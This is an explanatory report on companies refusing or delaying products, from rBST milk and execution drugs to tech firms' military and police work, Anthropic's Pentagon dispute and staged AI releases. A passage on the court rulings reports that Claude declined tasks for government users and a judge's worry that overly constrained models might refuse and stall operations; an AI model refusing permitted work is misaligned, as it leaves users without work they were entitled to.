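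Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, was early to refuse milk from cows treated with Monsanto's growth hormone, and it wanted to say so on its labels. Its co-founder Ben Cohen said in Democracy Now!'s *Monsanto Sues Milk Producer for Advertising* that Monsanto had pressed state legislators to forbid such labels. Ben & Jerry's, the yogurt maker Stonyfield Farm and a few others went to court. A settlement let them print that they opposed the hormone, as long as they added that the FDA had found no difference in the milk.

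Dairies that refused the hormone depended on their labels and on farmers' signed statements because, according to Purdue University, no test detects its use.

Oakhurst Dairy in Maine benefited from refusing the hormone. It gave farmers a bonus for not using it, and in about 2000 it began printing their pledge on its cartons. Its milk sales rose 10% in each of the next three years, eFeedLink (2003) reported. Monsanto sued in July 2003. The company called the pledge deceptive for implying that milk from untreated cows was better, according to Dairy Foods' *Monsanto Objects to Hormone Claim* (2003). Monsanto had not challenged the label until larger New England dairies took an interest, which suggests that it was more worried about imitators than about Oakhurst.

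Maine's attorney general supported the dairy in court and pointed out in *State Backs Oakhurst in Suit* (2003) that 70% of its sales were in the state. The two companies settled that December. Oakhurst kept its pledge and added the FDA's view in small print, according to the Sun Journal.

Other companies still copied the early refusals of rBST, and avoiding the hormone became the norm for fresh milk. *Will rBST RIP?* (Phillips, 2006) reported that Dean Foods and H.P. Hood were moving away from it by October 2006. *Monsanto Looks to Sell Dairy Hormone Business* (Martin and Pollack, 2008) listed Wal-Mart, Kroger and Publix among the supermarkets whose own-brand milk now came from untreated cows. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Hormone-free' milk spurs labeling debate*, a dairy industry representative said the label had once given sellers an edge but now merely kept them up with the times.

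Monsanto announced in August 2008 that it wanted to sell its cow hormone business, and Eli Lilly soon bought it for $300 million. Monsanto sold partly because of the big buyers, but also because the hormone was not a major part of its growth plans. One analyst quoted in *Posilac cow hormone receives attention because of health concerns* described losing it as "addition through subtraction".

The US Department of Agriculture surveyed dairy farms four times between 1996 and 2014 and published the results in *Trends in Dairy Cattle Health and Management Practices in the United States* (2022).

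| Year | Farms using the hormone | Cows receiving it | Cows receiving it in herds of 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 9.4% | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| 2002 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 34.1% |
| 2007 | 15.2% | 17.2% | 22.6% |
| 2014 | 9.7% | 14.7% | 18.7% |

The share of treated cows fell most before Wal-Mart switched. Dean Foods and Hood may explain some of that fall, but farmers also had their own reasons. *The Adoption and Disadoption of Recombinant Bovine Somatotropin*, an economic analysis of a national farm survey, found that a growing number of producers were giving up the hormone, which people had expected to revolutionize dairying. After 2007 many smaller farms stopped using it, but the share of treated cows fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Part of that fall could be sampling error, and the 2014 survey also counted cows that were not giving milk at the time, which lowers the figure. About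 one in seven American cows still received the hormone six years after supermarkets had supposedly ended its use.

Supermarkets controlled fresh milk but not all the milk that went into cheese and other products, so farmers who used the hormone still had buyers. That changed when processors also refused milk from treated cows. WPR's *Dairy Industry Experts Estimate Most Dairy Processors Won't Accept Milk From Cows* (2017) reported an estimate by the head of Wisconsin's cheese makers' association that nearly 90% of the state's milk would be free of the hormone in 2018. In *rBST*, Dickrell expected only a few pockets of use to remain nationally and blamed "ignorance, misinformation and fear". A Brazilian company interested in export markets bought the drug and its Georgia factory in 2018.

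Ben & Jerry's and Oakhurst probably deserve some credit for this, because they kept the labels legal and showed that the labels sold milk. But the companies large enough to change farming were following their customers. Kroger attributed its switch to "customers' increasing interest in their health and wellness". Another article in Dairy Foods disputed even that, citing surveys from 2004 to 2008 that found no drop in mothers' faith in milk. It argued that dairies should have offered hormone-free milk as a separate premium line instead of raising costs for everyone. The refusal may also have harmed the environment, since some studies reported by Scientific American's *Monsanto puts bovine growth hormone out to pasture* had found that the hormone reduced global warming by letting fewer cows produce the same amount of milk.

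### Modified potatoes

Fast-food companies got rid of Monsanto's modified potato much faster. The NewLeaf potato carried a gene for a toxin that repels the Colorado potato beetle, so farmers could spray less. American farmers planted 10,000 acres of it in 1996 and about 50,000 in 1999, roughly 5% of the potato crop. In 2000 output fell by about 80% after McDonald's, Burger King, Frito-Lay and the fry manufacturer McCain turned it down, according to *Monsanto drops its biotech potato*. Growers depended heavily on a few kinds of buyers because 49% of American potatoes became French fries and 11% became chips, according to the same article.

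Some growers stopped planting genetically modified potatoes before buyers refused them. Ronald Offutt of North Dakota, one of the country's largest potato growers, had planted modified varieties for about 20% of his crop. Procter & Gamble, which bought his potato flakes for Pringles, asked how long it would take him to switch to supplying only conventional potatoes. He dropped the modified ones, according to a 2000 news report republished by the farm policy group IATP. In March 2001, Monsanto announced that it would stop selling its modified potatoes after that spring.

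According to the same report, most food executives believed the technology was safe but worried that customers disliked it. An executive who thinks a potato is harmless and rejects it to protect sales is not abstaining on moral grounds. The companies' treatment of other crops fits this reading. They mostly kept buying modified soybeans, which would have been expensive to reject because they made up half of the American soybean crop and went into far more foods than potatoes did. Potatoes were the easiest modified crop to give up because almost all of the harvest was already conventional.

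Buyers' refusal was only part of the explanation. CropChoice's *Monsanto shelves transgenic potatoes* (2001) reports that potato prices were low and farmers did not want to pay Monsanto's fee for the technology. Those pressures might have kept the potato's market small, but they do not easily explain an 80% collapse in one year after a fivefold rise in three. A former manager at Monsanto's potato subsidiary said in CropChoice's *Monsanto Closes East Coast Seed Potato Plant* that farmers "weren't buying it because their customers wouldn't buy it". Some of those farmers presumably went back to spraying.

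The buyers' norm against genetically modified potatoes continued after the original product was gone. In November 2014 the American government cleared Innate, a potato that Simplot had designed to answer several of the old objections. It contains only potato genes and less of the substance that frying can turn into a possible carcinogen. McDonald's, a longtime Simplot customer, said it had no plans to buy it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *McDonald's says 'no plans' to adopt new GMO potato* (2014). Fortune (2016) reported the same refusal when Simplot was seeking approval for a version that might cut pesticide spraying by 25 to 45%.

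### Seeds engineered to be sterile

Monsanto faced a different kind of pressure over a technology it did not yet own. The Department of Agriculture and the cotton seed company Delta & Pine Land had patented a way to make crops produce sterile seeds, a technology campaigners named "Terminator". Farmers would have to buy new seed every year, which would protect a seed company's investment much better than a contract could. In 1998, Monsanto announced that it intended to merge with Delta & Pine Land.

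The main objection concerned poor farmers who plant seed saved from their own harvest. According to Halweil's *Monsanto drops the terminator*, Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a major funder of farm research, spoke to Monsanto's board in June 1999 about the possible effects on the estimated 80% of farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America who depend on saved seed. Vidal (1999) dates the meeting to July 14. By then, farmers' groups, environmentalists and aid agencies had been protesting for well over a year.

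In April 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell any gene protection system until an independent review was complete. In October its chief executive went further, promising in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation* (Shapiro, 1999) not to commercialize sterile seeds at all. He kept open the option of systems that would switch off only the valuable added gene and leave the seed fertile. ETC Group, which campaigned against the technology, objected in *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) that related work was continuing.

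Monsanto gave up little by making the promise. Shapiro wrote that the technology was at least five years from the market and might never work. Graham, in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, adds that the company's image and share price were suffering and that potential partners abroad might have been scared off. He thinks Conway's rebuke mattered most. Monsanto had good commercial reasons to listen to Conway, whose own motive may have been ethical.

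Monsanto kept the literal terms of its promise. In 2003 GMWatch complained in *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology* that a Monsanto employee had helped write a paper in favor of sterile seeds, but arguing for a technology is different from selling it. Monsanto finally bought Delta & Pine Land in 2007, and neither it nor any other company has sold such seeds to farmers. The promise alone probably doesn't explain this. In 2000 the countries in the United Nations biodiversity treaty recommended that governments not approve the seeds, and companies could still use contracts and patents to restrict what farmers did with seed. A firm that owns the key patent can keep a technology off the market, but almost nobody outside the seed industry wanted this one.

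### Drugs for executions

American states wanted drugs for executions that companies refused to sell them. Lethal injection usually involved an anesthetic, a drug that paralyzes the muscles, and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. The anesthetic was sodium thiopental until an American manufacturer stopped making it in 2009, according to The Independent. In 2011 the European Union banned exports of a sedative used in executions, and over the next five years more than 20 American and European drug companies restricted sales to prisons. They cited "either moral or business reasons", the Anchorage Daily News (2016) reported.

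In May 2016, Pfizer joined other drug makers in opposing the use of their products in executions. It said it made its products "to enhance and save the lives of the patients we serve", and it began screening wholesalers' sales of seven drugs and asking partners not to resell them to prisons. By then, all 25 companies with FDA approval to make potential execution drugs opposed this use (Dyer, 2016, *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions*).

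Pfizer may well have acted for moral reasons, but its decision to bar its drugs from use in executions is a weak test of that motive. The company had acquired several of the drugs in 2015 by buying Hospira, which already prohibited this use. American states executed 28 people that year, so the lost sales were tiny, and Pfizer's share price did not move on the day of the announcement, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

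When Pfizer moved in 2016 to block the use of its drugs in lethal injections, states had already found other suppliers. The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) reported that most states still carrying out executions were using anonymous compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order under looser rules than manufacturers face. Some states had turned to unapproved sellers abroad. Others had authorized different execution methods. *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* (2016) reported that Tennessee allowed the electric chair in 2014 if drugs ran out, and that in 2015 Utah approved firing squads and Oklahoma approved nitrogen gas.

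The yearly totals come from the Death Penalty Information Center (2026), a research group that tracks executions. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) lists 153 executions from 2022 to November 19, 2026. The 2026 figure is that number minus the center's totals for 2022 to 2025.

| Years | Executions in each year | Changes in supply or method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 | 46, 43, 43, 39 | EU export ban; drug companies begin to refuse |
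| 2014–2016 | 35, 28, 20 | Three states approve fallback methods; Pfizer refuses |
| 2017–2020 | 23, 25, 22, 17 | States rely on suppliers they will not name |
| 2021–2024 | 11, 18, 24, 25 | Alabama carries out the first nitrogen execution; South Carolina resumes executions |
| 2025–2026 | 47, 39 (to November 19) | Louisiana resumes executions |

Executions had already fallen by half between 1999, when there were 98, and 2010, so the companies' refusals may not fully explain the further halving by 2016. Courts were also sentencing fewer people to death, with new sentences falling from a peak of 325 in 1986 to 23 in 2025. Individual states provide better evidence of the companies' effect. South Carolina and Louisiana each went more than a decade without an execution because they could not get the drugs, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far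 this year*. Ohio's governor has halted executions until the legislature adopts a new method. Texas and Georgia found drugs and carried out 11 of the country's first 14 executions of 2016.

South Carolina resumed executions by lethal injection in September 2024 and used a firing squad the next year. Louisiana resumed with nitrogen in 2025. Most of the national increase in 2025 came from Florida, which went from one execution to 19. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025) attributes this to the governor's decisions, and the center's director also told Axios (*America is seeing an uptick in executions*, 2026) that the Trump administration had urged states on. The rest of the country had 24 executions in 2024, 28 in 2025, and 19 in 2026 by November 19. That day Florida carried out its 20th execution of the year, a state record, using a three-drug injection. Drug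 companies' refusals did not stop a governor who wanted executions and had a supplier.

The refusals changed how states execute people, and not always for the better. In October 2025 Alabama took nearly 40 minutes to execute Anthony Boyd with nitrogen, and he gasped for breath more than 225 times, according to media reports cited by The Intercept (2025). Alabama has never published its full procedure. In November 2026 Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit, although his lawyers and a group of legislators had asked for a delay over concerns about the drug's supplier (Death Penalty Information Center, *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers*, 2026). States' secrecy about their suppliers suggests that the drug industry's norm against supplying executions still has force, since a pharmacy that did so openly would risk protests and the loss of its own suppliers.

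### When users find another way

A refusal by suppliers has to be almost complete to work, but a refusal by buyers does not. If 24 of the 25 approved manufacturers had refused to sell execution drugs, the last one could have supplied every state. Even when all 25 refused, a few small pharmacies could make enough, because a state needs the drugs for only a handful of people each year. McDonald's and Frito-Lay needed only to make growers doubt that the modified potatoes would sell.

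How badly users want the technology matters at least as much as who controls the bottleneck. Farmers who gave up the hormone or the modified potato lost some income but kept their farms, so few had reason to build a separate trade for the refused product. States that wanted to carry out death sentences were more determined than ordinary customers usually are, and they could pass laws to hide their suppliers or legalize another method. South Carolina eventually did both, but it went about 13 years without an execution, so the refusal was far from a failure for prisoners who would otherwise have been executed in that time.

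## What followed when technology companies refused military and police work?

Since 2018 several technology companies have refused some work for armed forces or police. Their customers, like the states that wanted execution drugs, could look for other suppliers and write their own rules. In the most recent case, the US government also tried to punish the company that refused.

### Google and Project Maven

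The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The early version used machine learning to find and label objects such as vehicles in the footage. Google supplied software and engineering help. Most of its staff learned of this only in March 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned.

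In June Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military on matters such as cybersecurity and training, so this was selective adoption. In October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

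Maven continued without Google, whose nine months' notice gave the Pentagon time to find other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the most important. Its Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite pictures and other intelligence on one map, which officers use to choose targets. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, more than 50 times the $9 million that Google's was reportedly worth. According to leaked emails, Google's managers had hoped for much more than $9 million, so the company probably gave up a lot of future business.

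Google's biggest rivals did not copy its pledge. Within months, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's leaders publicly promised to keep supplying the military. Some AI developers had similar bans but dropped them before Google did. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed a ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to the American military that November. Google deleted its pledge on February 4, 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. It had returned to military computing more than two years earlier, as one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract.

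The protest may have had more effect on the Pentagon than on other companies. In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for AI, which require human judgment and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but don't rule out any kind of weapon. Officials had reason to want such principles after seeing that engineers could quit, though they might have written them anyway.

By 2026 Google was taking on classified work. A Reuters story carried by Hiru News cites a report that Google's agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". In February more than 100 Google workers had asked for limits on military use of Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). They had less leverage than the protesters of 2018. Google had fired about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and the Pentagon now had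 several other developers to choose from.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Fox News reported that the American military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions. Accounts of Maven's part in the war come mostly from the press. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

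One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

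Google's withdrawal from Maven kept its engineers out of a system that became central to American targeting, but it did not stop the system from growing. Google probably could not have made Maven safer by staying. In 2018 it was a subcontractor that helped label images, a role that would have given it little say over how officers chose targets eight years later.

### Facial recognition after 2020

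Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, including IBM's and Microsoft's. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Matching faces is a different task, but US government tests in 2019 found that many matching programs also made more false matches for Black and Asian people.

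In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. Within four days in June, three companies withdrew from the police market for facial recognition. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its face-matching service, Rekognition, for a year, then extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law governing it. In this report's terms, Amazon and Microsoft were delaying.

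None of the three seems to have given up much. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition to American police departments, and only a few police forces were publicly known to use Amazon's Rekognition. Specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already supplied most of the market and continued to do so. Clearview, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web, said in 2021 that more than 3,100 American law enforcement agencies were using its service.

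The companies have kept their promises in a narrow sense. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police, and said this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up. The next year a US government inventory showed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon's pause had covered only face matching by police in criminal investigations. Microsoft, by contrast, tightened the terms of an AI service in 2024 to forbid American police from using it for facial recognition.

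Several cities and states restricted the technology at around the same time.

| Date | Place | What the law did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco | Banned use by city agencies, including police | Still a ban |
| March 2020 | Washington State | Required public reports and, for tracking people, usually a warrant | Took effect in 2021 |
| June 2020 | Boston | Banned use by the city | Still a ban |
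| October 2020 | Vermont | Banned police use until the legislature allows it | Exception for child abuse cases |
| December 2020 | New Orleans | Banned police use | Allowed it for violent crimes in 2022 |
| 2021 | Virginia | Barred local police without the legislature's approval | Allowed it under conditions in 2022 |
| 2021 | Maine | Banned most government use | Exceptions for serious crimes from the start |

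San Francisco acted a year before the companies did, and civil rights groups had been campaigning in many of the other places. The companies' withdrawal may have helped legislators by showing that even the sellers had doubts. But it did not lead to the national law that Microsoft had set as its condition. Members of Congress proposed a moratorium in June 2020, but it never came to a vote.

Microsoft had more direct influence in Washington State, where it is based. It lobbied for the state's 2020 law, and the senator who sponsored the bill also worked for the company. This influence came from taking part in politics rather than abstaining, and it preceded Microsoft's public refusal. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the law as too weak, so campaigners may have been able to win a stricter one without Microsoft's involvement.

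### Axon and its ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the largest American supplier of police body cameras. Face matching on those cameras could give officers the names of people walking past. In June 2019 an ethics board of outside experts advised against adding it because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

Axon's refusal had a better chance of working than Amazon's because Axon supplied so many of the cameras that police already wore. To sell a department face matching, a rival would also have had to replace its cameras and video storage. One small competitor, Wolfcom, tried to sell body cameras with face matching in 2020 but did not change the market. Motorola Solutions, Axon's main competitor, told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could add the feature but had chosen for ethical reasons not to use it to scan passers-by.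 California banned face matching on police body cameras for three years in October 2019, about three months after Axon's decision, but the bill was already before the legislature when Axon made its announcement.

Police could get a similar result in other ways. An officer could take a still image from body camera footage and run it through Clearview's database afterward. In New Orleans, a private network of fixed cameras sent live alerts about wanted people to officers' phones until a newspaper's questions led the police chief to pause the alerts in 2025.

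The board's influence over Axon lasted about three years. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterward a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. It set up another advisory group, but most of the people who had won the promise on face matching had left, as the pacifist directors had at Albright & Wilson.

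In December 2025 Axon began a trial of face matching with about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. The cameras looked for people on a watch list of roughly 7,000, and officers did not see the results during their shifts. Smith described the trial as early research and said the technology had become more accurate. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, worried that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny. Better accuracy partly answered the board's 2019 objection, so the trial is consistent with Axon ending a delay. But Axon had set no criteria in advance for ending it, and it made the decision itself.

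### Anthropic's two refused uses

Anthropic wanted military customers. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon.) In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

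Anthropic's terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The limits therefore depended on the Pentagon following them.

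That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It refused autonomous weapons mainly because Claude could not yet use lethal force reliably, so this refusal was close to a delay. It objected to surveillance partly because of the model's errors and partly on moral grounds. Amodei argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated.

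The word "lawful" mattered partly because American agencies can buy some records of people's movements and online activity from commercial brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could study a few hundred people this way, but an AI system might be able to profile millions. If a court regarded each purchase as legal, the Pentagon's clause would allow the whole operation and Anthropic's would not. The two positions also differ on weapons because Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not forbid autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite that policy.

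On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat resembled Britain's takeover of Albright & Wilson's phosphorus works in 1916. Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept.

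President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on the afternoon of the deadline. Hegseth then announced the risk label and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to defense. Anthropic would have earned at most $100 million a year on average from the contract, but it feared that the combined measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions. More than 100 business customers asked the company what the label meant for them, and one partner moved a government project to a competing model.

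Pentagon officials still wanted Claude. Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities" in the February meeting, and his order gave the military up to six months to move to another supplier, so Anthropic could be replaced, but apparently not immediately. On March 4, Emil Michael, the official who had led the talks, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, although the formal designation was already complete.

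### What rivals signed

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. According to The Intercept (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Within about a week, OpenAI published additions to the agreement. It claimed that the deal had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

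Altman also said the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy", which critics took as a sign that the contract added little to rules the government was already supposed to follow. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept pointed out that OpenAI had offered no proof. If the contract only repeats current law, it forbids nothing that "all lawful uses" would allow. OpenAI's public promise may still matter, because breaking it would embarrass the company in front of its staff and users.

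On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then included Elon Musk's AI company, xAI), Reflection and, a few hours later, Oracle (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon said the technology was for "lawful operational use", DW reports. According to Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, the arrangement that OpenAI, Google and xAI had joined allows "any lawful use".

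Anthropic's refusal probably influenced what its rivals said. OpenAI announced nearly the same limits while Anthropic's were in the headlines, when a deal without them would have looked bad by comparison. It is hard to tell how far the limits bind, since the public has seen little of the contracts. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards. Such letters are the main sign of congressional interest in the refused uses, and Congress does not appear to have written either limit into law.

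Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google went further than their employers and filed a court brief supporting the company in their personal capacities. The industry's trade associations also backed Anthropic, but mostly because they worried the government might do the same to their members.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation. The law behind it covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticizing the administration. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

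Lin's strongest evidence was the timing. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a high-level security clearance. Nobody at the department raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In a single meeting, the department threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national defense and as a danger to it, which also suggests that the label was mainly a bargaining tool.

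A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 supply chain security law. By two votes to one, the judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They found that the department acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions on AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

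The courts disagreed in part about what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. The record before Lin showed that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a copy of Claude running on Pentagon systems, so the fear that the company would disable it during a battle was unfounded. But a model can still refuse a request because of how its maker trained it. The appeals court noted that Claude had more than once declined tasks for government users. In the one such incident that Lin's ruling describes, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On these facts, Katsas's worry applies about as well to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

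Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the Trump administration, defends the label on different grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may turn down the government's business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the military. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It is a weaker reason to forbid contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic, the part of Hegseth's order that went furthest beyond ordinary purchasing.

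The two rulings leave Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon's systems but free of the wider bans, unless a higher court changes this. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for other contractors too. Companies that have watched the case may hesitate to propose their own limits, which could weaken the norm Anthropic was trying to defend.

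The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because that court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael has ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

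Anthropic has done well outside the Pentagon. It says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still went public in November, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Hof, 2026). Parts of the government also kept dealing with it. In April, while the label was in force, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic was in a better position to refuse than most suppliers because it had a large civilian business and a model that officials found hard to do without.

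## How have safety-focused AI developers used delay and restraint?

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon limited what a customer could do with a model it already had. AI developers have more often restrained themselves at an earlier stage, by holding back a finished model or by promising not to train the next one until they could do so safely. Most of these choices were delays of between six weeks and about three years.

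### Finished models that stayed in the laboratory

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a user's text for several plausible paragraphs. It published a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

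Others had already released comparable models. In August two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September, and Google published one with 11 billion parameters in October. The delay therefore kept models of this size from the public for about six months.

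In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, which allowed it to charge for access and cut off abusers. Anthropic and Google later sold access the same way, but probably for financial reasons, with little influence from GPT-2's example. Staged release of downloadable models never became standard practice. Meta and several Chinese developers have published the full weights of powerful models, which are files of learned numbers that anyone can copy and run.

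Google held back its chatbots for about three years. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but the company let the public try only restricted demonstrations. Google cited safety and fairness. It also had business reasons to wait, since chatbots might undercut its search business and damage its reputation for accurate results. Two of the researchers behind the chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left and founded Character.AI to build the kind of product Google would not release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and its popularity led Google to open its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later.

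Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research rather than release it, because it did not want to speed up the race to build more capable systems. Claude went on sale about 11 months later, in March 2023. Anthropic said at the time that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first with a product like ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch. The decision delayed the chatbot race by about half a year at most, and may have achieved less. The Atlantic later reported that rumors of a chatbot at Anthropic had circulated inside OpenAI before it hurried ChatGPT out. If so, Claude added to the pressure on OpenAI even though it was unreleased. No other developer copied the decision,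 and few people outside the industry knew about it until the race had begun.

### How a promise to pause worked

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels patterned on the biosafety levels that had kept Walter Gilbert's group from working on human genes at Harvard. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own.

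Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute (the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model reached level 3, Anthropic needed strong security around the weights to continue training, because anyone who stole them would have the model. It also needed safeguards against dangerous uses before releasing the model. Training or release would stop until the protections it required were ready.

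DuPont's 1975 promise on CFCs left the company to judge when its condition was met. Anthropic tried to avoid that problem by naming the tests and safeguards in advance, but it still ran the tests and judged the results itself.

### What rivals and governments copied

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea and was urging the whole industry to adopt it. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI might therefore have written a similar policy without Anthropic's example, though perhaps not within three months.

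| Date | Document | What it provided for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No release if risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, and no further development if it stayed above "high" |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Put release or development on hold, or take extra precautions, if safeguards were not ready |
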